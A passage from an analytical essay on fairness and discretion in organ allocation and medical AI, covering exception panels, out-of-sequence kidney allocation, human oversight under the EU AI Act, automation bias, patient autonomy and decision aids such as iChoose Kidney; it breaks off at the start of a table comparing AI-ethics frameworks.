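Published rules are a better basis for deciding who gets an organ, because patients can read them, challenge them and expect the same treatment as everyone else. In Fetzer's press release, Dickerson says that people recognise moral ambiguity and "codify it via open debate into the allocative process". Public opinion belongs in that debate, before the software ranks anyone. But published rules can be wrong. A model trained before 2022 to follow American kidney rules would have learned to use the race adjustment. It should still have applied the rules in force when ranking patients, but a model that treated them as morally correct would not have helped anyone arguing to change them.

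There is therefore little reason to use a language model to rank patients, since ordinary software can already apply a formula. A language model might be more useful to people drafting the rules or discussing a case that the rules do not cover. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that such a system show several defensible answers, with an estimate of how often people choose each, and that it be able to defer to a person. This would suit a committee that wants to know where people disagree, but it would not help much when two patients are tied for an available kidney, because it must still go to one of them.

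For ties like these, the exchange could use Freedman's method or draw lots. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether their simulation counts for or against giving some patients priority. The coin-flip results support a lottery, at least when the difference between patients is small, because many people chose one when they had the option. A lottery would also keep hard-to-match patients from losing their chance because of a trait that no published rule mentions. If an exchange did want to favour younger patients, it could openly add age to its rules and defend the choice, instead of favouring them indirectly by using survey scores to break ties.

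## Clinical discretion and its limits

A published formula can set the order of a waiting list, but it leaves several decisions to doctors. Discretion is the freedom a rule gives someone to use their own judgement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared it to the hole in a doughnut, because discretion exists only as an area left open by the restrictions around it.

If the match run ranks a woman first for a liver and her surgeon refuses it because it is too big for her, the surgeon is using discretion, since the rules leave offer acceptance to the transplant team. If she ranks fortieth because her blood tests understate how ill she is, a review panel may raise her score. This overrides the formula, but another rule gives the panel that power. A procurement officer who sends the liver to the fortieth patient because her hospital is easy to reach has ignored the rules. The choice may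 turn out well, but nobody authorised the officer to make it, and the 39 people ranked above her will probably never learn that they were passed over.

Doctors use discretion when they decide whom to list, when they ask for an exception and when they refuse an offer. Only the requests for exceptions routinely go to outside reviewers. An American hospital that refuses an organ has to enter a reason, but the reasons can be uninformative. In the kidney offers that Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) examined in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, the largest category of reasons in 2024 was "other".

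### How panels judge exceptions

MELD can understate the danger to some patients. Someone with liver cancer, for example, may have fairly normal blood tests while the tumour grows. OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* explains that an American transplant programme can then ask for a higher score. The National Liver Review Board, a nationwide pool of liver physicians and surgeons, decides these requests using written guidance, and a programme can appeal a refusal. Some common diagnoses carry a standard exception that needs no review.

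OPTN regularly revises the guidance. It has proposed a recommended score for every diagnosis in the two main adult documents, which should make different reviewers less likely to give different scores to patients with the same illness. Another proposal, *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, would give cancer patients treated with immunotherapy a way to qualify.

In the United Kingdom, doctors can appeal for a patient who does not meet the criteria for joining the liver transplant waiting list. The National Appeals Panel has heard these cases since 2011. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and approval requires four votes. The other centres have 12 hours to respond if the patient is super-urgent, while less urgent cases normally take up to five working days. The panel considers whether the patient has a better than even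 chance of living five years with an acceptable quality of life, and whether the risk of dying within a year without a transplant is above 9%. It can also consider a very poor quality of life that a transplant should improve.

| Appeals, 2011 to 2020 | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (92.9%) |
| Adults, less urgent | 83 | 66 (79.5%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |
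| **Total** | **149** | **128 (85.9%)** |

The panel declined 19 appeals, 12 of them for patients with cancer, and doctors withdrew two others. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant. Approval for an ordinary place on the list brings no extra priority, so patients still had to wait, and ten became too ill for a transplant. Among the adults who had a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for planned first transplants.

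These results are good, though the comparison with national figures is flattering because half of the transplanted patients were under 40. They suggest that the panel does not waste livers, but they cannot show whether it is too strict, because nobody knows how long the patients it turned down would have lived with a transplant. The panel repeatedly approved transplants for some conditions, including acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. That is a reason to add those conditions to the ordinary criteria, so that doctors no longer have to appeal.

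An approval rate of 86% could mean that doctors choose their cases carefully or that the panel approves almost anything. The number of appeals helps to distinguish the two. The British panel heard about 15 a year, and Britain now carries out about 900 liver transplants a year from deceased donors. In American heart allocation, 30% to 40% of listings involve an exception, and regional boards approve more than 95% of requests, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. Doctors must argue in each request that their patient's need is as urgent as that of others with the same priority. Yet heart patients with exceptions die on the waiting list significantly less often than those who meet the standard criteria, so doctors probably overstate the danger in many requests. The boards also review requests retrospectively, when many patients have already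 received a heart.

According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, OPTN's 2018 reform tried to reduce the number of heart exceptions by adding the most common reasons for requesting one to the standard criteria. The share of listings with exceptions still rose.

### Whose promises a transplant team believes

Before listing a patient, American transplant programmes assess whether she will take her medicines and has someone to look after her. Parker and Chin (2020), in *Epistemic Authority and Trust in Shared Decision Making About Organ Transplantation*, argue that programmes unfairly distrust patients in these psychosocial assessments. In most of medicine, doctors believe what a patient says about her own life unless they have reason not to, but a transplant candidate has to convince the team. If she says that her sister will care for her and the team does not believe it, she may never join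 the list.

The evidence behind such judgements is weak. The best available questionnaire predicts failures of social support and episodes of organ rejection, but it has not reliably predicted survival in any group of patients. Its developers tested it mainly on white, well-educated people. Parker and Chin also cite research in which African American patients were more likely to be found "psychologically unfit" for a transplant. When liver allocation depended partly on doctors' subjective judgements, Black patients on the waiting list received transplants at a lower rate than white patients, a gap that disappeared after OPTN introduced MELD.

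Programmes have a financial reason to be cautious about whom they list. They must meet benchmarks for survival after a transplant, and Parker and Chin report that more than 20 programmes lost Medicare funding over ten years. The benchmarks penalise a hospital when a patient dies after surgery, but not when a patient it never listed dies. The Week (2024) cites a study of liver candidates in which centres kept 44% off the list, 17% of them for lack of money or social support.

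The best example supporting Parker and Chin comes from France, where doctors waived the usual requirement of six months without alcohol and gave early transplants to people with severe alcoholic hepatitis. Survival at six months was more than 50 percentage points higher than without a transplant, and few patients returned to drinking. But the French teams had selected these patients strictly, partly for their supportive families. The results are therefore strong evidence against a fixed six-month rule but much weaker evidence against assessing people's circumstances. Parker and Chin would keep the assessments, but they want a high threshold for excluding anyone and rigorous evidence that a transplant would do little good.

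Exception panels do little to correct these refusals, because transplant teams submit the requests, and a patient whose own team has decided against her has nobody to submit one for her.

### Treatments that bring priority

In October 2018, OPTN replaced the three tiers of its heart allocation system with six. A patient's tier now depends heavily on the treatment they receive, on the reasonable assumption that the sickest people need the most drastic support. Patients stable on a long-term implanted pump used to have the second-highest priority but now normally start in the fourth tier. A balloon pump, a temporary device that doctors thread into the main artery, can put a patient in the second tier.

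After the reform, doctors implanted significantly fewer long-term pumps and listed more patients with temporary devices, according to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports that, among high-urgency patients not on a heart-lung machine, the share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%.

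This does not prove that doctors were gaming the system. The new tiers may have moved more balloon-pump patients into the groups the researchers counted as high-urgency. Deaths on the waiting list also fell from 19% to 7%, and three-year survival after a transplant hardly changed. A doctor might honestly prefer a temporary device if a heart is likely to arrive within weeks.

Patients with rarer heart conditions provide stronger evidence. Critics of the reform had worried that it gave priority to patients treated with devices that generally do not help people with these conditions. OPTN had created exceptions for them, but *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that these patients seem to have reached the second tier through balloon pumps instead. This is hard to explain unless the priority influenced some of the treatment.

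A review panel would not catch this, because a doctor who inserts a balloon pump needs no exception and can usually give a medical reason for using one. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. OPTN has since approved a change that would move patients with long-term pumps up to the third tier after six years and to the second after eight. Many patients and hospitals think these waits are too long.

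Any ranking system that rewards something its users control can have the same effect. If a city's housing software gives extra points for an eviction notice, advisers may tell families to stay in their homes until they receive one.

### Organs that skip the list

American procurement organisations used to depart from the match run only rarely. Wilkerson (2025) reports in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that allocation out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. A New York Times investigation, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below the patient who should have received the offer.

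In a typical case, procurement staff stop making offers in order and call a hospital they expect to accept the kidney. According to Yu and colleagues, that hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients, and the hospitals passed over may never learn that it was available.

The procurement organisations call this a rescue pathway. Their association, AOPO (2025), said in its reply to the investigation that 8,570 recovered kidneys went unused in 2023 after more than 26 million offers. Hospitals had declined each rescued kidney more than 200 times on average. The association argues that if staff kept working through the list, more kidneys would deteriorate before anyone accepted them.

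Yu and colleagues tested this defence with pairs of kidneys. They found 4,313 donors with one kidney that was allocated in the normal order and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same person are usually of similar quality, so the first one's success is evidence that the second was usable too. In 2020 staff typically abandoned the order for the second kidney at about the 393rd place on the list, and by 2024 they did so at about the 28th.

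| | Kidney allocated in order | Kidney allocated out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hours without a blood supply | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Typical distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients who had not yet needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |

Survival did not differ significantly between the two groups of recipients. If staff had mainly wanted a quick acceptance, they could have offered the second kidney to the hospital that took the first, but only about 15% of these kidneys went there in 2024. The association's average of 200 refusals is compatible with these findings, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals can greatly raise an average.

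The comparison has limits. National records do not show whether only one of a donor's kidneys was damaged, and a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. The pairs also account for only 38% of the out-of-sequence kidneys in the study. The rest came from donors whose kidneys all went out of sequence, and the argument about waste may be stronger for those.

American regulations allow some departures from the allocation order to prevent waste. But OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes government advice that only transplant centres, not procurement organisations, may make them, and only for organs that would otherwise be wasted. OPTN adds that the number of unused organs rose as such departures spread. That does not settle the argument, because procurement organisations say they skipped patients because more organs were going unused.

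*Fixing a Mismatch* defends departures from the ranked list that save a kidney at risk of going unused, but proposes a better solution, which is to write them into the rules, for example by giving older local patients priority for older kidneys. A surgeon could then place such a kidney quickly without skipping anyone.

The government has intervened since 2025. According to OPTN's response plan (2025), the Health Secretary told OPTN in February to tighten its definitions and bring its members into compliance. In August HRSA launched a public dashboard of possible out-of-sequence cases, described in *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. HRSA also began to produce reports on all 55 procurement organisations. Its *Sample Allocation Compliance Report* compares an organisation's rate of departures with the national rate, breaks it down by reason, and records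 how early in the list the departures began.

OPTN is also trying to authorise some departures in advance. A working group has drafted a faster pathway for kidneys that are hard to place, and in January its leaders proposed that every offer be electronic, time-stamped and open to audit, according to OPTN. Any pilot needs board approval, a time limit and a protocol on OPTN's website (OPTN, 2025). By OPTN's April 2026 meeting, some of this work was still in development or on hold.

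The practice declined anyway, to 15.2% of allocations by June 2025, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. It later fell to about 9% of transplants, according to a New York Times report that aritang quotes in *Good news for the weekend?*. OPTN attributes the early decline to closer oversight, which seems right, since OPTN's new pathway was not yet in use.

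If skipping patients had been preventing much waste, more kidneys should have gone unused as skipping declined. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares the years before and after November 2024. Out-of-sequence allocation of kidneys fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while the share of kidneys that hospitals used rose from 66.9% to 71.5% for Black donors and from 70.1% to 72.1% for other donors. These figures make it harder to accept preventing waste as a general explanation for skipping, but they do not prove that skipping was useless, because OPTN also changed how it graded kidneys at the start of the second year, which may have increased their use.

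### What human oversight requires

AI law also provides for human discretion. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. After this year's postponement, Article 14 will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

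Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the power to intervene but little guidance on how to use it. Suppose a recruiter moves a candidate from fiftieth place to first. She may have noticed that the software misread a foreign degree, or she may know the candidate's father. Article 14 does not specify which reasons are valid or require her to give one. It generally requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The act also requires systems to keep logs, but nobody has to check whether one recruiter overrides the software far more often than her colleagues, or does so mostly in favour of men.

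A law that covers border control, exams and credit scores cannot list every valid reason, so leaving the details to others is defensible. But somebody has to supply those details, and an employer could satisfy Article 14 without doing so.

### When doctors follow AI and when they don't

The power to overrule an AI model is not enough if doctors don't notice its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own and about 76% with help from a reasonably good model. Accuracy fell to about 62% among those shown predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia far too often in people over 80. Showing them which parts of the X-ray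 had influenced the model did not significantly help.

Training does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who saw only correct advice from a chatbot scored about 85%. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, though they were free to ignore the advice.

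Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 25 of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Access barely improved their scores on difficult cases, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, but the doctors had no chance to do the same, so some doctors may never have seen its best answers.

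These tests were small or artificial, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes could be harder to catch, because a doctor who has found the software right fifty times in a row has little reason to check the next answer.

To find out whether oversight works, somebody has to follow up what happened to the patients, because counting overrides will not show it. Suppose a model correctly sorts 90 of 100 patients into urgent and not urgent. A doctor who never overrides it gets 90 right. Another overrides it 20 times, correcting six mistakes but reversing 14 correct answers, and gets 82 right. A third overrides it eight times, correcting six mistakes and reversing two correct answers, and gets 94 right. When there are only two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

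### Writing a rule for discretion

An organisation that uses AI to rank people needs a rule for departing from the ranking. A city that uses software to rank applicants for subsidised flats could take the British liver panel as a model.

| Question | UK liver appeals | A possible housing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for an exception? | Doctors at a transplant centre | Housing officers and applicants |
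| On what grounds? | Expected survival and quality of life | Facts the software lacks or has wrong, such as recent violence at home |
| Who decides? | The other transplant centres | Two officers who have not dealt with the applicant |
| How quickly? | 12 hours or five working days | One day in an emergency, otherwise a week |

The city should also say which grounds do not justify an exception. Accepting an officer's sense that a family is deserving would bring back the method of the Seattle dialysis committee. Applicants need to be able to request exceptions themselves, because an officer who distrusts an applicant is unlikely to request one for her.

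For each departure, the office should record the reason, the people who approved it and the applicants who lost a place. Any departure filed under "other" should require a written explanation. Every few months, someone outside the team could compare officers, neighbourhoods and groups of applicants, and look for sudden changes in anything that earns points. If the same exception is approved repeatedly, the city should change the formula. If officers keep departing from the ranking without permission, the city needs to find out whether they are doing favours or coping with a rule that does not work.

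The timing of review should depend on whether a mistake can be undone. If an officer wrongly moves an applicant up the list, the city can move her back next week, so a later check may be enough. Once a family has moved into a flat, the mistake is much harder to correct, so the second officer should review the case before anyone hands over the keys.

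## Patient autonomy

A patient exercises autonomy when she makes an informed and voluntary choice about her own treatment. She needs to understand what the treatment involves and what would probably happen without it, and nobody may pressure or trick her into agreeing. Protecting autonomy is also a principle in AI guidelines, but there the word often means that people should keep control over machines.

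### Patients' choices and human control

The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that people who interact with AI must be able to "keep full and effective self-determination over themselves", a principle that a doctor could readily accept. But the passage, reproduced in *Respect for human autonomy*, then discusses how to divide work between people and machines, and concludes that this means "securing human oversight". PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the requirement that the group based on this principle, which is that AI systems should support people's decisions and "allow for human oversight".

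The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar principle for AI in health care. As the Asian Development Bank quotes it, protecting autonomy means that "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The same sentence goes on to cover privacy and then patients' informed consent. The WHO expert group uses autonomy in its medical sense in a separate list of basic moral requirements, which the UN's telecommunications agency ITU (2022) also published. In that list, autonomy concerns people's interest in making decisions about their own lives, with an "informed understanding" of the choice.

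Human control over a medical decision does not guarantee the patient's autonomy. Suppose a man with heart failure wants comfort care and software recommends it, but his doctor overrules the software and implants a pump without asking him. The doctor violated the man's autonomy, even though a human was in control throughout. A patient can also exercise her autonomy by handing some control to a machine, as a woman with diabetes does when she chooses a pump that sets her insulin doses.

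Haller, Brazhnik and Fenton (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Decision‐Making for End‐Stage Organ Failure*, write that autonomy requires "patients and clinicians" to retain control over decisions. This requirement protects both groups from losing control to the AI, but does not specify what should happen when they disagree with each other.

### Choosing an organ but not a rank

A transplant patient has a good deal of say over what happens to her own body. She can decline to join the waiting list or refuse an organ that her hospital wants to accept. She can also accept a riskier organ, such as a kidney from an older donor, in the hope of a shorter wait. She cannot choose her place in the ranking, because moving her up would move other people down without their consent.

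Respect for the people being ranked therefore has to take other forms. Someone who ranks twentieth for a liver should be able to find out which rules put her there, hear about changes to those rules before they affect her, and challenge mistakes in her data. Sarah Meredith, the British liver patient who learned of her score by accident, had trouble getting any of these. Giving her reasons, notice and a way to appeal would have respected her ability to understand and dispute the result, even though she could not have chosen it.

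### One built-in goal

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that AI could bring paternalism back into medicine. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without regard to its quality.

Suppose an intensive treatment would give a patient 30 months, 14 of them with severe side effects, while a milder one would give her 24 months, four of them with severe side effects. A system that counts only length of life would rank the intensive treatment first, but the milder one gives her 20 months without severe side effects instead of 16. If she values a month with severe side effects at less than 40% of a month without them, the milder treatment is better for her.

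McDougall saw two dangers in the ranking of treatments. The ranking follows a goal that may not be the patient's, and nothing encourages her or her doctor to notice that it involves a value judgement, so they may assume that the first treatment on the list is the right answer. McDougall did not think that discussing the patient's values afterwards was enough, since the patient would then be reacting to a list already ordered according to somebody else's priorities.

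McDougall proposed value-flexible design, in which the system ranks treatments by what the individual patient cares about. For example, it would ask the patient how bad the side effects seem to her before ranking anything. An existing approach, value-sensitive design, considers human values throughout the design of a technology, but designers had mostly applied it to values that a whole community shares. McDougall wanted to accommodate patients whose values differ.

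If a system never collects a patient's preferences, the danger is that she never works out what they are. A doctor could easily miss this, because the patient has not refused anything. Paternalism may not be quite the right word for the problem, since *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines it as acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference, and here the patient has expressed none.

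Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that Watson was machine learning and not AI, but few people would now draw that distinction, and it makes little difference to McDougall's argument. He also thought that machine learning was well placed to take account of individual values, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such systems must be impersonal, but it supports McDougall's remedy.

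Di Nucci's third and more interesting reply is that autonomy requires patients to take part in decisions but doesn't require them to shape the evidence behind those decisions, and Watson only gave advice. If a ranked list puts pressure on patients, so do doctors' own recommendations, and doctors should have worried about those all along. He even suspected that adding a patient's values to the calculation would make the advice opaque and "not purely medical", so that doctor and patient could no longer responsibly base a decision on it.

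However, *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* points out that sorting chemotherapy regimens into recommended and not recommended already involves a value judgement, because regimens can trade longevity against comfort in different ways. A system could meet both concerns by first showing separate estimates of the expected months of life and of side effects, and then a ranking with the patient's own weighting beside it. She could then distinguish the medical evidence from her own values.

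In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) propose an empirical test borrowed from research on patient decision aids. It measures value-congruence, the extent to which patients choose treatments that fit what they say matters to them. If 70 out of 100 patients do so after talking to a doctor alone, but only 55 out of 100 do when the doctor also uses Watson, then Watson is probably steering some of them away from what they want. The test would not detect a system that persuaded patients to care more about survival, because their choices would still fit their stated values. It would still have been a better guide to Watson's effects than argument alone.

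### iChoose Kidney

A tool can also inform a choice without ranking the options. iChoose Kidney, a calculator developed at Emory University, estimates a patient's risk of dying on dialysis and with a transplant. Patzer, Basu and colleagues built it from the records of more than 700,000 Americans with kidney failure (*iChoose Kidney*, 2016). Many such patients know very little about their prospects. Patzer and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% had never discussed their life expectancy with their doctors.

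The calculator adds up a patient's risk factors to get a total, *s*, and converts it into a probability:

Risk of death = e^s / (1 + e^s)

The next table applies the published three-year equations to a 60-year-old white man with diabetes and high blood pressure who has been on dialysis for less than six months.

| | Dialysis | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.8457 | −5.4292 |
| Age (60 × 0.0388 or 0.0382) | +2.3280 | +2.2920 |
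| Diabetes | +0.0169 | +0.4013 |
| High blood pressure | −0.4696 | −0.2000 |
| **Total (*s*)** | **−0.9704** | **−2.9359** |
| **Risk of death within three years** | **27.5%** | **5.0%** |

If he had been on dialysis for more than a year before the transplant, the second risk would be 8.0%. These numbers are useful to someone wondering whether to start the long assessment for a transplant, and he can compare them without knowing any statistics.

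The calculator's estimates probably make a transplant look better than it is. Doctors choose healthier people for transplants, and the transplant patients in the data were on average 15 years younger than those on dialysis. The equations adjust for age but not for everything a surgeon notices. Patzer and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say the calculator suits people who are not yet on a waiting list, because those already on one tend to survive longer on dialysis than it predicts. The predictions are moderately accurate, with a c-statistic of about 0.70 for both treatments.

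In the equations, high blood pressure also appears to protect the same man, whose risk on dialysis would be 37.7% without it. As with the cancers that seemed to prolong life in the British liver score, the most likely explanation is who ends up in which group in the records. For an otherwise identical Black man, the risks are 21.9% on dialysis and 4.9% with a transplant, so a transplant appears to lower his risk by 17 percentage points instead of 22. This may match the averages in the data, but it gives Black patients, who already face more obstacles to getting a transplant, a weaker reason to seek one. Emory University's *For Healthcare Providers* still lists race among the characteristics used in the estimates.

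*Effect of the iChoose Kidney decision aid in improving knowledge about treatment* (Patzer, McPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of the calculator with 470 patients at three transplant centres. Scores on a nine-question knowledge test rose by 1.1 points among patients who used the calculator and by 0.4 among those who received only the standard education. Similar proportions of the two groups (74.3% and 70.5%) went on to join a waiting list, attract an enquiry from a living donor or have a transplant, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

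That second result is disappointing if the aim is more transplants, but it is neither good nor bad for autonomy, because a well-informed patient may reasonably decide to stay on dialysis. Autonomy would be better served if more patients made choices that fitted their values, which neither measure can show.

*Ethics and Algorithms to Navigate AI’s Emerging Role in Organ Transplantation* (Salybekov, Yerkos and colleagues, 2025) calls iChoose Kidney "a perfect tool" for people with kidney disease. That is too generous, because the calculator forecasts only death and survival, and Patzer and colleagues themselves say that quality of life may matter more to some patients. McDougall's complaint about a single goal therefore also applies here, although less strongly, because the calculator shows two risks side by side and leaves the patient to decide how much each matters.

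Emory discourages using the calculator with patients who do not want a transplant, presumably to avoid pressuring them. But refusing a treatment should also be an informed choice. A woman who prefers dialysis because she wrongly believes that most transplant patients die within a year especially needs to see the figures. If she still prefers dialysis after seeing them, her doctor can stop using the calculator with her.

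myKIDNEY, a newer aid for older patients, does more to bring out their values. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* describes it as a website that combines personal survival estimates with exercises to help patients work out what matters to them.

### Accuracy and explanation

Replacing iChoose Kidney's simple equations with a more complex model might improve its predictions, but doctors would find the results harder to explain. Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, suggests that this trade-off should come out differently at different stages of transplantation. An opaque but more accurate model may be more acceptable for deciding whether to take an organ, provided the patient consents, than for allocation. The argument seems to have four premises:

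1. Some models predict better than the alternatives but cannot be explained well.
2. Accepting an offer mainly concerns one patient, who can agree to rely on such a model.
3. Allocation decides between the competing claims of many patients, who cannot each agree to the method.
4. People who lose out when a public resource is shared deserve reasons that they can examine.

Suppose a man has to decide whether to accept a kidney from a 68-year-old donor. An opaque model gives him a 90% chance of being alive in five years if he accepts it and 82% if he waits for a better one. If he knows how often the model's past forecasts came true, he can sensibly rely on it, much as people rely on a weather forecast without understanding the physics. But a woman whom a similar model ranks thirtieth can learn from its good track record only that the ranking works well on average, not why 29 people come before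 her.

The obvious objection is that less accurate rankings lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque model would allocate 1,000 livers so that 850 recipients were alive after five years, and an explainable model would allocate them so that 840 were. Choosing the explainable model would give everyone better reasons, but ten more recipients would die within five years, and those ten would surely have preferred the opaque model.

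The strength of this objection depends on whether the gap is real. Primc cites reviews in which machine-learning models consistently predict better than MELD and similar scores. But better predictions save lives only if they change who gets an organ and the model predicts the right thing. The British liver score shows how easy it is to choose the wrong prediction target. Opaque models may also hide errors that lead to deaths. Researchers found the cancer anomaly by running imaginary patients through the score. They could test an opaque model the same way if its owner gave them access, but it would be harder to find and correct the cause of a strange result.

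The allocation body could also take a middle course by publishing the weights and using an opaque model only to estimate survival. The woman in thirtieth place would then know how much expected survival counted and what her own estimate was, but not how the model produced it. Primc warns that explaining individual predictions does not by itself make a ranking auditable, so the body would have to publish the whole rule that turns the estimates into a ranking.

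Primc's claim about allocation is a good default, but it should not be absolute. If careful trials showed that an opaque model saved ten more people for every 1,000 livers, and that no group of patients did worse, it would be hard to justify rejecting it. The allocation body would then owe patients more in other ways, including published weights, independent tests and a way to correct their data.

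The claim about accepting an offer needs more qualification than Primc gives it. If an American liver centre uses an opaque model to screen offers, the patient cannot consent to each use of it, because she never hears about the offers the centre declines. The centre would have to ask for her consent when it adds her to the waiting list, and explain that the model will affect which organs she can consider. A patient's decision can also affect others, since a kidney that many hospitals refuse may deteriorate before anyone takes it.

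### Consent to the use of AI

The WHO suggests that one way to protect autonomy is to let people choose which medical decisions involve AI, according to Diplomatic Courier's *WHO issues guidelines for ethical AI in health sector*. Haller and colleagues think that patients and clinicians should both be free, as far as possible, to decide whether and how to use AI.

Asking for consent to the use of a model is workable when the advice concerns a patient's own treatment. A doctor who has used a model to compare dialysis with a transplant can tell the patient so, and can discuss the choice without it if the patient prefers. The consent is voluntary only if the patient can refuse without losing the appointment or being sent to the back of a queue.

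However, asking for consent to every calculation would be pointless. Doctors have used formulas for decades without asking permission for each one, and patients given many consent forms about software are unlikely to read them all. It seems more sensible to ask when knowing about the AI could reasonably change a patient's decision, for example because nobody can explain its advice or because it ranks the options by a goal the patient may not share.

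A right to opt out of algorithmic scoring would not work in organ allocation. Patients who opted out would have to be ranked another way, and those with low scores would have a strong incentive to ask for that. A patient can leave the list, but that is hardly a free choice for someone whose liver is failing. Although patients cannot refuse the algorithm, they are entitled to know that it ranks them and how.

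### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask the family what the patient would have wanted. Relatives are often wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and relatives tried to guess their answers. The relatives were right 68% of the time.

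The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would estimate what a patient would want based on the preferences of people similar in characteristics such as age and sex. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writings and past decisions, so that the prediction would reflect the patient's own preferences, not just those of similar people.

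To be useful, such software would have to predict patients' wishes better than their families do, and overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of that. If 80% of people in some condition would refuse a ventilator, a program that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time. That beats the relatives' 68%, but the program is wrong about every patient who would have wanted the ventilator. Wrongly withholding a ventilator is also worse than wrongly providing one, because doctors can switch the machine off later but can't reverse a death.

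Critics also doubt that a correct prediction amounts to respect for autonomy. A man may have refused ventilation for religious reasons unrelated to his age or sex, and a correct prediction based on those facts would not reflect his reasons. Another fear is paternalism, which *AI knows best?*, a commentary on such software, lists among the traps in its subtitle. Defenders can reply that families guess too, often while frightened and exhausted, and that nobody calls it paternalism when a daughter gets her father's wishes slightly wrong. That is true, but many people want their family to decide for them even if the family sometimes guesses wrong. A predictor is probably best used to give relatives something to think about when they do not know what the patient would want, with its error rate clearly shown.

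The same technology could be used in transplantation to predict whether someone who has died would have agreed to donate. This use deserves more suspicion, because a ventilator prediction is supposed to serve the patient himself, whereas a donation prediction would serve people who need his organs. The software's developers would also be under pressure to find more donors.

### Chatbots and patients' values

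Language models could in principle provide the value-flexible advice that McDougall wanted, because they can ask a patient what matters to her and follow up on vague answers. Haller and colleagues hope that AI will help patients weigh longer life against independence or relief from symptoms. This is still more an aim than a finding, and they think widespread use is a few years away.

The evidence so far is mixed at best. In 2025 Anudeex Shetty and colleagues published VITAL, a set of health questions that people answer differently depending on their values. They tested eight language models and found that existing methods for making models reflect such differences worked poorly. In the kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, models also often departed from people's priorities, but those experiments were about choosing between strangers, so they do not show how a model treats a patient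 who is asking about herself. Newer models may do better.

Before a hospital lets patients use a chatbot, it could test whether the chatbot's advice takes their values into account. It could describe the same 74-year-old with kidney failure twice, once as wanting to see his granddaughter's wedding in three years and once as dreading spending his remaining time in clinics. If the advice is the same both times, it doesn't depend on his values. The hospital should also describe him without mentioning his values. A good adviser would then ask about them before recommending anything.

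## What AI-ethics frameworks leave out, and how far allocation rules reach

OPTN publishes the formula that ranks lung patients, and it restored the waiting time that a race-based equation had cost Black kidney patients. Few people ranked by other software can expect as much. This record suggests five questions to ask of any general framework for AI ethics:

1. Does it require a stated rule about who comes first?
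2. Does it require reasons for leaving some facts about people out of the ranking?
3. Does it offer a way to weigh competing claims?
4. Does it require anyone to monitor who gains and who loses?
5. Does it provide a remedy for people who wrongly lose their place?

### Six frameworks compared

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is voluntary and covers subjects from education to the environment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a shorter list of principles that more than 47 countries adhere to, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*. The WHO's principles cover only health. The European Union has its expert group's 2019 guidelines and the binding AI Act. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a voluntary method for managing AI risks.

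| Framework | Who comes first | What may not count | Weighing competing claims | Monitoring | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
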